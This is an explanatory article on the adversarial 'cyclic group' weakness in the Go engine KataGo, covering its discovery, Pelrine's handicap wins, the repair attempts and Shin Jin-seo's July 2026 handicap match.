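People can easily see the danger by counting the empty points next to the ring, and they know to act when few are left. The stones inside have few empty points of their own and cannot escape, so they are easy to capture. Wang and colleagues thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimated that amateurs could defend against these attacks almost every time. Both judgements come from analysing the positions, not from testing beginners, but the attacker's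 poor results against people support them.

KataGo's evaluation depends heavily on whether the stones form a closed ring, although this makes no difference to a person's count. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone so that a ring was no longer closed. The best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

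More search helps KataGo only if it looks far enough ahead to see the capture. When KataGo used 1,600 visits per move, an early version of the attacker captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. When KataGo used ten million visits, the fully trained attacker took an average of 8.4 moves after that point. The attacker had apparently learned to set traps that took longer to close. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and had it search each one with a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five. A person who understands the trap can search much less far ahead and still recognize the danger by counting the empty points around the ring.

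### Pelrine's games

Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. It was the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given nine stones would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

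Pelrine could not have won by memorising the attacker's moves, because his opponents did not repeat the attacker's games. He had to build the inner group, get the engine to surround it with a ring of stones, and enclose that ring before the engine defended it. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He had to predict that the engine would leave the ring undefended for long enough, but not where it would play instead.

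Pelrine understood the fault well, if understanding an idea means using it correctly in new positions. He could also adapt the method to a different engine, whereas the attacking program, without further training, won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo.

Pelrine could use the fault on his own, but a program had found it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this fault. Large ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary games. A player who noticed KataGo neglecting one would also have had good reason to assume that it had a defence.

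### Attempts to repair the fault

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and it won nearly half of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

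Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defenses of their own. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The second was a new Go program built with a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table shows results for attackers trained specifically against each program or a closely related one.

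| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022, before any repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | 59% |
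| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each version of KataGo faced a different attacker, and some attackers had trained more effectively than others, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat. The repairs worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on. For example, the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 3% against the May 2024 version. But a new attacker could usually find another kind of ring that worked, such as a larger one or one with a different shape inside. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all of these rings in the same way.

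KataGo's chief developer, David Wu, had suggested that the older type of network learned to judge a group's safety from its immediate surroundings, which could fail on large groups. The transformer's results suggest that the network type is not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. An engine that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so it rarely loses a ring and has little chance to learn that rings can be captured.

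One attacker found an unrelated fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

A human expert could still repeat several of the newer attacks by hand. However, Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing in May 2024, so their results do not show how vulnerable the engine was by 2026.

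### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin, then 26, played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He took Black and began each game with two handicap stones, a head start worth about 18.5 points. According to Segye Ilbo, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds for each move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and ran on four high-end consumer graphics cards. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo made 145 moves in the longest game, so it could have used at most about 48 minutes.

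Before the match, most people in the Go world thought that even one win would be a good result for Shin (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). KataGo had dominated professionals who received two stones and had often beaten those who received three or four. Some analysts told The Korea Times that as many as six might be necessary. Shin was more hopeful and aimed to win all three games, although International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong engine with two stones in practice.

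The broadcast gave Shin a 99% win probability at the start. That figure described play at the engine's own level, at which KataGo would almost never lose with Black from that position. It was compatible with expecting Shin to lose two games out of three, although Segye Ilbo's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* presented the figure as showing that he was the overwhelming favourite.

### Game 1: an unfamiliar approach

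The weaker player's handicap stones are already on the board, so White moves first. KataGo had usually opened their practice games differently, but this time it began on the 4-4 point in the upper left corner. On its second move, it approached Black's upper right corner from three spaces away, on the fourth line. Hong Min-pyo, the South Korean national team coach, said while commentating on television that he had never seen the move in his life, according to Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*.

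Shin could no longer rely on the patterns he knew from practice, but it is doubtful that the strange move cost him the game. International Business Times Australia says that he struggled to answer it. Segye Ilbo says that he stayed calm and kept his lead into the middle game, and it blames a mistake at move 90 for the loss. Kyunghyang Shinmun puts the turning point at about move 70.

With his lead nearly gone, Shin tried at move 102 to surround and capture a large white group in the centre. This was risky because he needed an answer to every defence, and KataGo was likely to find the best defence. KataGo saved the group easily. Shin played on until move 245 before resigning, partly because the rules allowed him to resign only late in the game and after a heavy loss. He now thought that winning even one game would be hard.

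### Game 2: a quarter of the board from memory

KataGo began the second game on the same 4-4 point. Shin answered on the 4-4 point in the lower right, and KataGo soon invaded that corner at the 3-3 point. Shin could have chosen a short, simple continuation, but he steered the game into the flying dagger, one of the longest known joseki. By move 53, after about five minutes, a quarter of the board was settled.

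The choice left Shin with less to predict. Professionals had studied the sequence with engines for years, so he knew how KataGo was likely to continue. KataGo made 27 of the first 53 moves, nearly a fifth of all its moves in the game. The sequence also filled much of the board, so KataGo had less room to create complications later.

Pelrine had looked for positions that KataGo misjudged, but Shin chose one that it handles well. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions, partly to improve its play in this joseki. Shin was already ahead, so he did not need KataGo to make a mistake, and correct play by both sides would preserve his lead.

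Shin said before the match that he would avoid fighting as much as possible. In the middle game, though, he cut the white group in the centre instead of connecting his own stones safely. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that he checked the clock first and would not have risked the cut if he had been short of time. KataGo's counterattack lowered his win probability to 89%, and he said afterwards that he had briefly thought he might lose. He won by 4.5 points.

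Reports differ on when he made the cut. Korea JoongAng Daily puts it at move 102, Kyunghyang Shinmun at move 160, and International Business Times Australia after move 150. Segye Ilbo says Shin's failed attack in the first game came at move 102, so that number may come from a mix-up between the two games. Most reports say the second game lasted 290 moves, but Yangcheng Evening News gives 299.

### Game 3: leaving the expected line

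In the third game KataGo opened on a 3-4 point, on the third line from one edge and the fourth from the other. When Shin had answered this opening in practice on the matching point in the opposite corner, the games had always been similar. He said his *seungnyul* in that line had been very high. The Korean word can mean either an engine's win probability or the share of games a player wins. If he had never beaten such an engine in practice, he must have meant the engine's estimate.

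Shin thought for 2 minutes and 25 seconds and chose the other 3-4 point in that corner. He just wanted a new path. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he did not know what followed, though KataGo probably did. His choice therefore made KataGo's next moves harder for him to predict, but he liked his position after the opening.

Shin made the rest of the game easier to predict by keeping it quiet. A player who overlooks one reply can lose 20 or 30 points in a fight between several weak groups, but may lose only a point or two when both sides are surrounding territory with secure groups. In the upper right, Shin accepted a small loss to avoid complications. By about move 80 he had built a large area from the top of the board to the centre, and he counted the score repeatedly to check that he could keep playing safely and still win. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

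The Korea Times says that Shin's win probability never fell below 95%, while Kyunghyang Shinmun, Segye Ilbo and Seoul Shinmun say that it stayed at 99%. By either account, KataGo never came close to overtaking him.

Lee Sedol had gambled with move 78 when he was losing to AlphaGo. KataGo doesn't take such chances, and Shin thought this was a weakness. It selects moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, so it doesn't set traps that only a human would fall into. Shin could therefore give up a few points for safety without expecting KataGo to change its approach. But he said this strategy would hardly work in an even game, where he would have no lead to protect and would have to return to his usual fighting style.

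### How much the match proves

Three games are too few to measure Shin's chances against KataGo. If he had a one-in-three chance of winning each game, he would win one on average, as most forecasters expected, but he would win at least two in 26% of such matches. The forecast was reasonable even though he won more games than it predicted. If his chance had been only one in ten, he would have won two or more games less than 3% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence against the most pessimistic views.

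Shin told The Korea Times that he still could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two handicap stones.

He also depended on the head start. He began each game 18.5 points ahead and finished the second 4.5 points ahead, so KataGo gained 14 points on him. In the third it gained seven. If he had started level and lost the same number of points, he would have lost both games. He gave up some of those points by playing safely, so he would probably do better than this in an even game, but these scores are no reason to think that he would win one.

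Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, thought Shin would have struggled even with three stones if players had not spent ten years learning from engines. This is plausible because the joseki in game 2 came from such study. However, the match cannot show how much of Shin's success came from stronger play in general and how much from knowing KataGo's habits. He could test this by playing an equally strong engine that he had never practised against.

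Yangcheng Evening News reports that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent assumes it has already worked out a good continuation, and this affects how he plays. The assumption is usually right, but a player who trusted KataGo's handling of its rings would have missed the chance to win. Pelrine knew that KataGo's evaluation of these positions was unreliable, and he used this to beat it even after giving it nine handicap stones.

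Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo without a handicap at least three years before September 2026, when PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly reported that Shin was the first human to defeat it. The Korea Times claims only that Shin was the first person to win an official match against KataGo under these handicap terms.
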